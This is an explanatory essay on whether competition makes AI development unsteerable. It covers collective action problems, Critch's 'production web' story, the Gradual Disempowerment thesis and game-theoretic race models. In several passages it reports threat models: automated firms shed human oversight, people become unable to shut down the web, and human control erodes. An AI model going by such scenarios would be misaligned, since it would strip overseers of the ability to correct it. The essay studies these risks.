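# Can anyone steer AI development? Diffuse decisions, competition and the prospects for collective control

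## The claim that nobody steers AI development

Artificial intelligence (AI) development means building computer systems that do tasks which otherwise take human thought, such as writing, programming and planning. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most capable systems. Development also depends on the choices of customers, chip makers, investors who pay for computing power, researchers who publish methods and move between employers, and governments that fund the technology, regulate it or compete over it. "Frontier" refers to the most capable AI systems at a given time and the companies that build them.

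People who follow AI development disagree about whether anyone can steer it as a whole. A common answer is that nobody can. On this view, AI progress is the sum of many choices, each reasonable for whoever makes it. A researcher accepts a job that another researcher would otherwise take. A company trains a larger model because its rivals will train theirs anyway. A government regulates lightly for fear that the industry will go elsewhere. People who hold this view conclude that the overall result can't be changed by anyone, because nobody chose it.

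Both enthusiasts and critics of AI hold versions of the claim that nobody steers its development. The start-up Mechanize has defended one in an essay on inevitability. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) finds another in a video lecture that the US senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025. It argues that Sanders, like almost every influential American who speaks about AI, presents it as a force that no particular person or entity is in charge of. Yet Sanders also wants a 32-hour working week without loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy. These proposals make little sense unless governments can still act, so he seems to accept that nobody is in charge of AI but reject the idea that nothing can be done.

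### Four claims in one

The argument packs together four claims that need separate support:

1. No one decides the total.
2. If any one actor changed course, the outcome would change little.
3. No actor can afford to change course alone.
4. Therefore no coalition or government can steer either.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* against a similar bundling in arguments about extinction, where people often treat evidence for one step as evidence for the whole chain.

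Few dispute that no one decides the overall course of AI development. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, Grey and Segerie (2025) use the category of "systemic" risks for threats that no single actor intended and for which many share responsibility. But the lack of a single decision-maker does little to settle whether AI development can be steered. No one decides the price of bread or the amount of traffic in a city, yet governments influence both by taxing bread and building ring roads.

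Whether one actor's change of course matters depends on replaceability, the degree to which others would do what that actor declines to do, and how soon. Timing deserves more attention than it usually gets. If a company abandons a project and a rival completes it two weeks later, almost nothing has changed, but a delay of two years might leave time to pass a law or develop a new safety method.

The claim about what an actor would lose by restraint concerns unilateral restraint, which means slowing down, holding back or adding safeguards without any assurance that rivals will do the same. How much influence an actor has over AI development doesn't determine whether it could bear that loss.

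The claim that nobody steers AI development usually rests on a collective action problem, in which the choice that is best for each actor leaves all of them worse off when they all make it. Social scientists have studied such problems for decades and don't treat them as hopeless. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of his review with Seth Baum, De Neufville (2021) describes government regulation, private markets and community self-organisation as remedies, though he thinks no single one works for every case.

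The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) that shows why the fourth claim does not follow from the other three. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. But each farm's waste costs every farm, including itself, $1 a month, so when they all pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month.

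No farmer decides how dirty the water gets. If one farmer buys a filter, the pollution falls by a thousandth. That farmer saves $1, pays $300 and ends the month with a $299 loss. So the first three claims all hold on the lake. Yet if all thousand farms run filters, each earns $700 instead of nothing. When only *k* farms filter, each of them earns *k* − 300 dollars, so 301 farms are enough for each to do better than it did in the fully polluted lake. Those 301 are the minimum coalition, the smallest group whose members gain from showing restraint together even if everyone outside it races.

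But a member who switches the filter off is $299 better off whatever the others do, so a promise alone probably won't hold the coalition together. It would hold if a lake authority could see which filters were running and fined every farmer whose filter was off $300 a month, even if the farmers remained just as selfish.

AI development may differ from the lake example. Perhaps no authority has jurisdiction over every developer, outsiders can't tell whether a developer is following the rules, or the first developer to break them would gain control of the field. Any of these would make the pessimistic conclusion more plausible, but each is an additional premise that needs its own evidence.

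### Who counts as a single actor, and what there is to steer

How well the claims hold up depends on the actor. For a researcher thinking of resigning from a frontier company, the problem is mostly that leaving changes little, since other people can usually do the work and want the job. Researchers are harder to replace if they have a rare skill, or hold evidence of a danger that no colleague will disclose. Resigning is normally a realistic option for a researcher, because it means losing income and perhaps some influence but rarely ends a career.

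For a company, the difficulty is more often what it would lose by holding back. A company that stops training new models risks losing revenue, staff and its next round of funding, and may drop out of the frontier altogether. If it was ahead of the others, its absence could still make a visible difference for a while. Some companies sit at a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain held by so few firms or states that they can limit everyone downstream. Such a company has no ready replacement, so the claim that one actor changes little is false in its case, whatever it might lose by holding back.

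A state can bind every company in its territory at once, which no company can do to its rivals, but it has no such authority over other states. The claim that no government can steer AI development therefore combines two worries. One is that a government can't control its own companies, and the other is that doing so would put it at too great a disadvantage while other governments leave theirs unrestrained. Addressing the first requires domestic law and the competence to enforce it, while the second requires agreements with other governments or enough leverage over them to make agreement unnecessary.

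The pace of progress is probably the hardest part of AI development to steer, because the fastest capable developer sets it. Pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without stopping development, needs either cooperation from most of the developers who could take the lead or an actor that controls a chokepoint. De Neufville notes that some collective action problems depend mainly on one actor's effort while others need contributions from many, and pacing seems to be the second kind.

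Individual companies do, however, choose what kinds of system they build. One company can publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and its rivals cannot recall the copies, however cautious they are. A single actor may therefore have considerable power to spread a capability but almost none to contain it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls early technical and organisational decisions of this sort "foundational imprints" because later systems may inherit them.

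Safeguards fall in between. A company can add them to its own products without asking anybody, at some cost, but they protect people only from those products. Decisions about use are the most local. A school can keep a chatbot out of its examinations whether or not other schools do. States have more influence here than talk of an unstoppable race suggests. Jedlička points to reports and public tests in which some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive requests, in keeping with China's binding rules on generated content. If those tests are right, one government has shaped how the systems in its market behave without disrupting competition over their capabilities.

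### Autonomous technology, from Ellul to Alexander

The idea is older than AI. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul set it out in full in *The Technological Society*, first published in French in 1954. Ellul used the word "technique" for any method that people adopt for its efficiency, including office routines as well as machine tools. He argued that once people can compare two methods by their results, they have little real choice between them, because whoever keeps the worse method falls behind. Nobody needs to direct this kind of progress, which builds up from the small improvements of thousands of anonymous technicians, none of whom sees the whole.

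The American political theorist Langdon Winner took up the theme in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), which studies why so many thinkers had come to believe that technology was out of control. In a later essay, which Technology and Society quotes, he wrote that scholars had come to describe technology as the product of negotiation between social groups, which could have gone another way at many points. Nearly everyone else, he said, still thought that people must scramble to keep up with developments "beyond deliberation and judgement".

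Scholars call the popular view technological determinism. In its strong form, as Jedlička explains it, technology follows an internal logic and dictates social change. In a weaker form, society also shapes technology, but technical momentum matters more. Against both, he cites the historian Alex Roland, who says that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. This metaphor works well for one person deciding alone, but when many developers compete, a few who adopt a technology may leave the rest little choice but to follow. Someone can therefore reject technological determinism and still think that nobody steers AI development.

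Alexander's essay describes a pattern he finds in fourteen settings, from arms races to cancer. He calls it Moloch, after an ancient god who demanded sacrifice, borrowing the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. In a competition that rewards one thing, competitors get a chance to gain more of it by sacrificing something else. Those who take the chance prosper and the rest drop out, until everybody has made the sacrifice and nobody is ahead. One of his examples is an island of rats that make art in their spare time. As the population reaches what the island can feed, a sect that gives up art to forage loses fewer of its young. After some generations no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it dies out.

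Alexander leaves open the possibility that a coalition could coordinate successfully, though people often read the essay as a counsel of despair. He asks why the world isn't already much worse and gives four reasons. Resources are sometimes plentiful. Physical limits stop some races early. Markets and elections reward firms and politicians for giving people roughly what they want. And people coordinate, which to him means an agreement plus some way of enforcing it. He fears that new technology will weaken the first three, and that the institutions that do the coordinating are made up of people in competitions of their own. A great deal would then depend on coordination.

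Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that the pessimistic conclusion depends on people being wholly selfish, and that the picture improves if they are assumed to be 95% selfish instead. But in the lake example, a farmer who cares a little about the neighbours still has $299 a month to lose. The objection has more force when restraint requires little sacrifice. A scientist loses practically nothing by praising colleagues whose methods are slightly stricter than average, and if enough scientists do so, the field's standards will rise without any agreement.

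Alexander's examples also mix two situations that call for different remedies. On the lake, a farmer gains by cheating even when everyone else is honest, so the remedy is an inspector with the power to fine. Elsewhere in the essay, he imagines a country whose citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must kill anyone who refuses, or who fails to punish a refusal. Everybody hates the rule and keeps it only because they expect everybody else to enforce it. If they all came to expect the others to stop, they would stop too, and nobody would want to go back, so a believable announcement might be enough. This is close to what theorists call an assurance game, in which each actor prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the others will show restraint too.

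In the second situation, each party's choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. If AI development is an assurance game, the belief that nobody can steer it could be one reason nobody does. If it is more like the lake, changing people's minds would achieve much less.

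### Firms that automate step by step

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, gave the most explicit version of this idea for AI in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He starts with the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person is distracted, the others keep walking and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is also "agent-agnostic" because it reaches the same end whichever agents carry out the steps; whoever is in front leads, and the leader can change several times on the way. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, commented (as tkgilbert) that in such cases roles and market structure explain more than the behaviour of particular firms.

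Critch then tells a story about companies. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Rival software firms turn it into management assistants, which study a company's cash flows, workflows and internal messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work. Companies that leave decisions to people start to fall behind, so they automate as well.

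The most automated companies make deals faster and increasingly trade with one another, in materials, construction, property and utilities, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can improve the management software. Within a few years machines have replaced almost all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Banks are too slow for the web, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Goods are plentiful and very cheap, which makes it hard to prove in court that anyone has suffered harm. By the time people understand that the companies no longer serve them, people depend on the web too much to shut it down, and it gradually uses up the land, water and air they need to live.

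The variations on Critch's story matter more than the story itself, because they all end the same way. In a second version, the engineers automate before the managers do. In a third, the banks keep up by automating too, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose significance. In these stories, competitive pressure pushes events back toward the same ending, whichever firm or country tries to do something different.

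The argument includes little explanation of why the owners' interests would no longer be served if each automated manager does what its board wants. One possible reason is competition over speed. At first the board meets regularly with the automated chief executive and corrects its course, but the meetings slow the company down. When a rival cuts its own meetings, the board tells the system to go ahead without asking. Every board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but competition law may forbid them to agree on it.

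These stories are invented, so they can show that an outcome is coherent but not that it is likely. The third version also assumes that governments fail, with countries undercutting one another and nobody attempting a treaty. It shows what follows if states don't cooperate, but gives no reason to think they can't. Critch himself calls the problem tractable. He wants developers to give AI systems a strong preference against harming people, and he wants governments and industries to ease the competitive pressure. He also notes that, in the restaurant example, if the aim is to keep one person from going, persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading that person to leave the group. Collective change is therefore sometimes easier than individual change, even though it involves more people.

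### When the means of control wear away

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, come closer to the claim that no coalition can steer AI development, because their argument concerns the institutions that would have to form one. They write that economies and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and roughly 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI that does the work better and more cheaply would remove that dependence.

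Competition pushes companies and states to hand control to AI. A company that insists on close human oversight makes decisions more slowly than one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human administrators and soldiers worries about states that don't. Those that resist handing over control lose their place to those that accept it. This can happen even if no AI system plots to take control and AI progress is gradual.

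Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily notice what was happening and coordinate. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on influencing politicians and public opinion. Remedies can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and supports citizens who have lost their jobs, those citizens depend on the state for their income, but the state no longer needs their taxes. The paper compares this to countries that live on oil, where rulers who need little tax from the population have less reason to listen to it. Kulveit and colleagues add that methods for making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough, and that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

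This argument is that the means of joint control may weaken as AI takes over more of the work, so a coalition that could form today might be impossible to form later. It does not rule out joint control now, while states still need their citizens and companies still need staff. It is therefore weaker than the blanket claim that nobody can steer AI development and, unlike that claim, gives a reason to act early.

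Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues follow the feedback loops that speed up the loss of human influence and ignore those that would slow it, such as strikes, political movements and open conflict. People have resisted disruptive technology before, from the Luddites who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 to the screenwriters who bargained over AI in 2023. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. His objection makes it less plausible that people would lose power passively, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI-assisted surveillance and policing to make protest less effective, which partly answers the objection. Neither side has measured whether opposition can grow faster than the means of suppressing it.

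### What could count as evidence

A formal model can test the step from the first three claims to the fourth, as the lake example does, by working out when a coalition benefits its members and when they would stay in it. It can't establish which payoffs the AI companies face. In laboratory experiments, people playing such games sometimes cooperate where the theory predicts that selfish players won't. But these volunteers play for a few dollars, so their choices may not show how a board that has committed billions would act.

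History bears most directly on the fourth claim, that competition always defeats coalitions. One clear case of rivals jointly holding back a valuable technology would refute it. Failures to do so are weaker evidence for the claim, because people may not have tried very hard, or may have had weaker reasons for restraint than they have with AI.

The best evidence on replaceability is probably industry data on how many firms can train a frontier system, who supplies their chips, and how many months rivals take to match a new model. Cases in which a company held back alone can confirm or correct that picture by showing whether someone else filled the gap, how quickly, and what the company lost by holding back. But these companies chose to hold back, so they may have been the ones best able to bear the loss.

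Surveys and open letters can help distinguish an assurance game, in which each actor would hold back if the others did, from a commons problem, in which each would still gain by carrying on. To do so, they must ask what people would do if others joined them. Signing a letter is easy, so the answers need checking against behaviour. Attempts at joint restraint come closest to directly testing whether a coalition can steer AI development. When one fails, it is useful to find out whether members cheated, whether nobody could check on them, or whether the actors who mattered never joined.

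## Formal models in which reasonable choices produce a race nobody wants

The polluted lake in Alexander's essay is an example of a more general model. Suppose *n* developers each choose between racing and restraint. A developer that races gains *g*, perhaps from sales and investment. But each racer also lowers every developer's payoff, including its own, by *h*, perhaps because hasty work raises the risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry. If *k* developers race, each of them ends up with *g* − *kh*, and each developer that holds back ends up with −*kh*.

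A developer that expects *k* of the others to race gets −*kh* if it holds back. If it races, it gains *g* but adds one more racer, so it gets *g* − (*k* + 1)*h*. The difference is *g* − *h* whatever the others do, so racing is the best choice for each developer if *g* exceeds *h*. But when all of them race, each gets *g* − *nh*, which is a loss if *g* is less than *nh*.

With five developers, *g* = 3 and *h* = 1, the payoffs are:

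| Developers racing | Each racer gets | Each developer that holds back gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | −1 | −4 |
| 5 | −2 | – |

If all five developers hold back, each gets 0, and if all five race, each gets −2. A lone racer gets 2. A developer that holds back alone gets −4, which is 2 less than if it had raced with the others. Its restraint leaves each of the other four better off by 1, half of what they lose when everyone races. If nobody else takes over the work it gave up, one company's restraint therefore makes a visible difference, unlike one farmer's filter on a lake with a thousand farms. The claim that a single actor changes little is weaker in a small industry, but the claim that it would be worse off acting alone is as strong as before.

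The dilemma exists only when the harm is intermediate. With *g* = 3 and five developers, *h* has to lie between 0.6 and 3. Below 0.6, developers do better if they all race than if they all hold back. Above 3, a developer would stop even if nobody else did, because the harm to itself from racing would exceed its gain. So someone who thinks AI is nearly harmless and someone who thinks building it is suicidal can both deny that developers face a dilemma, for opposite reasons. Adding developers widens the range by lowering its minimum, which falls to 0.15 with twenty developers.

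Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, draws on work by Thomas Schelling and Robyn Dawes to list five conditions for a dilemma of this kind. The example already meets four of them, which together describe a collective action problem. The fifth is that agreements are hard to enforce, which the example's arithmetic does not establish. Dasdan thinks AI development meets all five and points to the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on governing such weapons. But armies at war are among the least likely parties to restrain themselves, so the case is weak evidence about companies or states at peace. The paper is also a preliminary working paper.

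### Teams that trade safety for a better chance of winning

Real developers have more than two options, and the harm they risk is uncertain rather than fixed. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) includes both features.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

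A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* sets how much skill matters. When *µ* is large, the gaps in skill between teams are usually too big for any team to close by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. They first consider the case where no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. They thought this was close to the situation of AI research at the time, because people knew their resources but not how hard the task was. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning, rather than losing to an equally careful rival, is worth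 *s* × *e*. But the team also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least as large as *en*.

The formula shows why adding teams makes this race more dangerous. The reward for cutting back on safety stays the same, but each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness will probably never matter.

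With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. The five teams cut safety equally, so none gains an advantage. Each still has a one-in-five chance of winning, but the chance of avoiding disaster is 20%, so its expected payoff is a fifth of 0.2, or 0.04. If all five took full precautions, each team's expected payoff would be 0.2.

If one of two teams in the model moves to complete safety while the other stays at *s* = 0.5, the careful team wins one race in eight, its expected payoff falls from 0.25 to 0.125, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to about 44%. In a race of five, a team that does the same wins less than one time in ten thousand, and the risk stays at 80%. Its restraint has almost no effect because one of the careless teams builds the AI anyway. In the earlier example, each racer did its own share of damage, so one fewer racer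 meant less damage.

The risk also depends on what the teams know about each other. A team that knows only its own capability takes more care the stronger it is, since a strong team expects to win without cutting safety. If everyone's capability is public, the result depends on the gap between the best team and the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety below the leader's by more than that gap. The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to the gap divided by the enmity *e*, where the runner-up has nothing to gain by undercutting it. With a lead of 0.3, the risk of disaster is 70% at full enmity (*e* = 1) and 40% at *e* = 0.5.

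For *µ* = 1, the paper's formulas give these average risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Whether it is safer for capabilities to be private or public depends on the model's parameters. When enmity is only 0.5, making them public is safer. But with two teams at full enmity and *µ* = 2, the risk is 33% when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public.

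Extra teams don't always increase the risk either. If each team knows only its own capability, with *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner of a five-team race is rarely weak.

These percentages are not forecasts. The highest ones come from assuming full enmity, which means that a team on course to lose would not mind a disaster, and probably few companies see a competitor's success that way. The directions of the effects are more useful than their sizes. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them, and favouring lines of research in which cutting corners gains little. All three would change the conditions of the race rather than rely on one team to behave better within it.

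### When everyone means well

Developers could also do something harmful even without rivalry. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several actors who care only about the common good, each able to take a step that would affect all the others. Each actor estimates the value of the step, with some error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive.

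Suppose the step is harmful, and each of *n* actors has a probability *p* of misjudging it. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.1, this is 41% for five actors and 88% for twenty. In the paper's example, the typical error is as large as the harm itself, so each actor has about a 16% chance of getting it wrong, and with four actors the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. One of the historical cases is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but hadn't.

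Publishing an open-weight model fits the pattern well, since nobody can recall the copies. If twenty companies hold equally capable models and each has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly judging publication safe, at least one will probably publish. Removing the profit from publication wouldn't solve this, because the company that publishes thinks it is doing good.

The formula overstates the risk of a wrongful release when actors make the same mistakes. If all twenty companies rely on one flawed safety test, they will mostly be wrong together, and the chance stays near 10%. Real companies read the same papers and hire from one another, so the true chance is probably between 10% and 88%.

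The same arithmetic applies to joint restraint when a plan needs everyone's consent, because any one actor can block it. If each of twenty governments has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good treaty, and all twenty must approve it, the treaty has an 88% chance of failing. Bostrom and colleagues give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example. A pact that can start without the last few signatures avoids this problem, but it then has to work without those governments.

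One remedy is for each actor to be more sceptical of a step that several others could have taken and didn't, since the actor about to take it has probably overestimated its value. Another is to let the group decide. With five actors and *p* = 0.1, a majority wrongly favours the step less than 1% of the time, whereas the step is wrongly taken 41% of the time when each can act alone. But the result depends on who gets a vote. Some people are unable to take the step only because they thought it was a bad idea and so never acquired the means. Leaving them out biases the vote towards going ahead. In AI, a vote limited to those able to build frontier systems would exclude everyone who declined to build them because of the danger.

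Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that their advice might have blocked much of what people now regard as progress, because it came from mavericks whom their contemporaries wanted to stop. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, would presumably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War if he had polled his colleagues. They reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good. Their case is most persuasive for steps that can't be undone, because a group that wrongly delays can still change its mind.

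The curse and the dilemma can also occur together. In the five-developer example, a developer that estimates the harm *h* at more than 3 will stop voluntarily. If developers disagree about the harm, the ones still racing will be those with the lowest estimates, and they are more likely than the rest to have underestimated it.

### How later models change the picture

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when a race for AI is a dilemma. It models a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing better, rather than calculate their best move, and shows which kind of behaviour spreads.

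Pairs of developers race over many rounds, with a small benefit in each round and a large prize at the end. An unsafe developer skips precautions, which saves their cost and lets it work *s* times as fast as a safe one. It also risks a setback that wipes out its winnings, with probability *p* if it never takes precautions.

In a short race, the prize outweighs all other payoffs. Two safe developers share it, while two unsafe ones share it *s* times sooner, but each unsafe developer has a probability *p* of suffering a setback and losing its share. If *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*, they do better when both are safe. However, an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize unless it suffers the setback. Because of this temptation, safe behaviour spreads only if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*).

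If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, as in the five-developer example, developers face a dilemma because they would be better off if they were all safe but tend to become unsafe. Above 78%, safe behaviour prevails without regulation, and below 33%, developers are better off being unsafe even when everyone is. When more than two teams race, the range in which safety prevails without regulation disappears, because at least one team is likely to be unsafe and finish first.

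In long races, by contrast, the income from each round matters more than the distant prize. Safe behaviour usually spreads, and the chance of being caught restrains unsafe developers. For some parameter values there is still a dilemma, but here developers are more careful than is good for them as a group. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators need to know how long the race will be, and that in some long races they should encourage risk-taking.

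That advice depends on measuring welfare as the developers' average payoff. A company might accept a 30% chance of losing its winnings. But the model leaves out customers and bystanders. If a failure injured them, or cost much more than the prize was worth, safety would become better for society at a risk well below 33%.

Han and colleagues also include developers that start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, use a similar model but add developers that start out unsafe and then copy. In one version, these developers outperform the other types when a developer that is always unsafe runs a 60% risk. Leaving them out of a model may therefore make races look more cooperative than they are.

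In *Racing to the Precipice* the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. Two states compete, and a state that is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m*, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead improves the odds of winning. A state with a lead of 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 73% if it is 10 and 99% if it is 50. When *m* is low, the outcome is mostly luck and giving up safety for a slightly higher score barely improves a state's chance of winning, so states keep their precautions. The risk of disaster generally rises with *m*.

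Luck also changes the finding about information. Two states that can see each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they find they are close. In a worked example with strong enmity, making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them secret only when *m* is above 6. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about too much information therefore applies to races between bitter rivals in which small leads are decisive. It does little to justify secrecy when nobody knows which line of research will succeed.

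Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about a large arsenal without showing it. American officials believed they were far behind and built as fast as they could. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The paper matches one historical case to each combination of secrecy and gap between rivals, so the cases show that the mechanism is plausible but don't test it.

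They also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If both sides run dangerous tests during the race, the loser can cause the disaster too. Suppose the two sides' precautions count equally, enmity is complete and neither side knows its own or its rival's capabilities. Each side then takes half the precautions it would take if only the winner's counted (unless it would have been completely safe anyway), because half of its effort now protects a rival's victory, which it doesn't value.

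*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can wait until they know how to use a technology more safely. A state that is behind usually waits if it is only moderately hostile to the leader, or too weak to have much chance. A hostile state that is not far behind would rather gamble than wait. Then the danger falls if it catches up, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* a smaller known gap always means less safety. So holding a rival back, for example by denying it advanced chips, might lower the risk or raise it, depending on how hostile the rival is and how far behind it ends up.

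Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that a safety improvement can lose some or all of its benefit. States that have avoided the most powerful version of a technology because it is so dangerous may start using it once it is somewhat safer.

Fernández Domingos and Han count Polborn (2025) and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) among recent models of how uncertainty and rivalry between states can lead to risky deployment or too little investment in safety.

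### Which conclusions survive without the assumptions

The very high risks in *Racing to the Precipice* depend on the winner taking nearly everything. If the losers still do well, because they share the benefits or can catch up later, enmity and risk are both low. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities and *µ* = 1, the risk is 80% at full enmity but disappears once *e* falls to 0.2. The five-developer dilemma has no winner, so it doesn't depend on this assumption. If AI turns out to be an ordinary industry with several profitable firms, it is much harder to argue that competition will remove almost all precautions, though each firm may still take fewer than they would all like.

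*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a dispute among experts over how much being first is worth. Some think the first state to build AI far beyond human ability could dominate the world. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could still protect a rival's nuclear deterrent, and others expect spies to make any lead short-lived. But competitors act on what they believe the prize is worth. Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a government that believes this will act as if *e* were close to 1, even if the sceptics are right.

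Most of these models also assume that safety measures slow developers down. In the five-developer example, racing leaves a developer 2 better off than restraint. If customers' trust gave careful developers a benefit worth more than 2, every developer would hold back out of self-interest. *Who's Driving?* (2025) similarly argues that joint investment in safety becomes more valuable as more developers take part, and that rules built on this could make cooperation the better choice for each.

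If either is true, the prediction that rivals will cut corners fails. The dilemma over pace would remain even if no safeguard put a company at a disadvantage, because a company that deliberately slows its progress gives up speed by definition.

The assumption that actors are alike is plainly false, and dropping it has mixed effects. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) stresses how much companies differ in power and influence. If one of the five developers gains only 0.8 by racing and loses 1, it will hold back whatever the others do. The other four still race and end up with −1 each, so such an exception reduces the harm but doesn't end the race.

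A large lead helps more. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader takes full precautions when capabilities are public and its lead is at least as large as *e*. Inequality also gives the parties something to trade. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

Differences between actors make the unilateralist's curse worse, because caution by most of an industry gives little protection against one reckless member. If five actors each have a 10% chance of misjudging a harmful step and taking it, the chance that at least one does so is 41%. If four of them have a 1% chance and the fifth has a 46% chance, the average is still 10%, but the chance that at least one goes ahead rises to 48%.

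The five-developer dilemma assumes that the developers share the harm. If each racer had to bear all the harm it caused, it would lose 5 to gain 3, and nobody would race. Liability law is meant to achieve this, but it might not be enough in a short race for a big prize. In the model by Han and colleagues, the setback falls entirely on the unsafe developer, but the dilemma still arises because that developer also takes the prize away from a careful rival.

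If all the harm falls on outsiders instead, each developer gains 3 by racing and loses nothing, so all five race and none regrets it. The public would be harmed, but the developers would have no collective action problem, because an agreement to hold back would leave each of them worse off. Restraint would then have to come from the people who bear the harm, acting through governments that can impose it.

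## Formal models in which the problem is solved

In the five-developer example, each developer that races gains 3 but lowers the payoff of all five, including itself, by 1. So they all race and end up with −2 each, though each would get 0 if they all held back. No developer can escape this outcome alone, but a group can in several ways. Each way has different requirements, so whether any of them would work for AI depends on what its developers and governments can provide.

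### How many developers are enough

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) is an economist's study of either-or choices that affect other people. One example is professional ice hockey players who went without helmets. Many thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he went without because the other players did. If the league required helmets, he said, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind".

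Without a league to make the rule, some of the players would have to start by themselves. Schelling used *k* for the size of the minimum coalition. In the five-developer example, each member of a group of *k* gives up *g* and avoids *kh* in harm, so members gain from restraint if *kh* is greater than *g*. With *g* = 3 and *h* = 1, three developers would only break even, but four would each get −1 instead of −2.

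The fifth developer keeps racing and gets 2. Every developer would therefore most like to be the one left out, and if they all wait for the others to form the group, it never forms.

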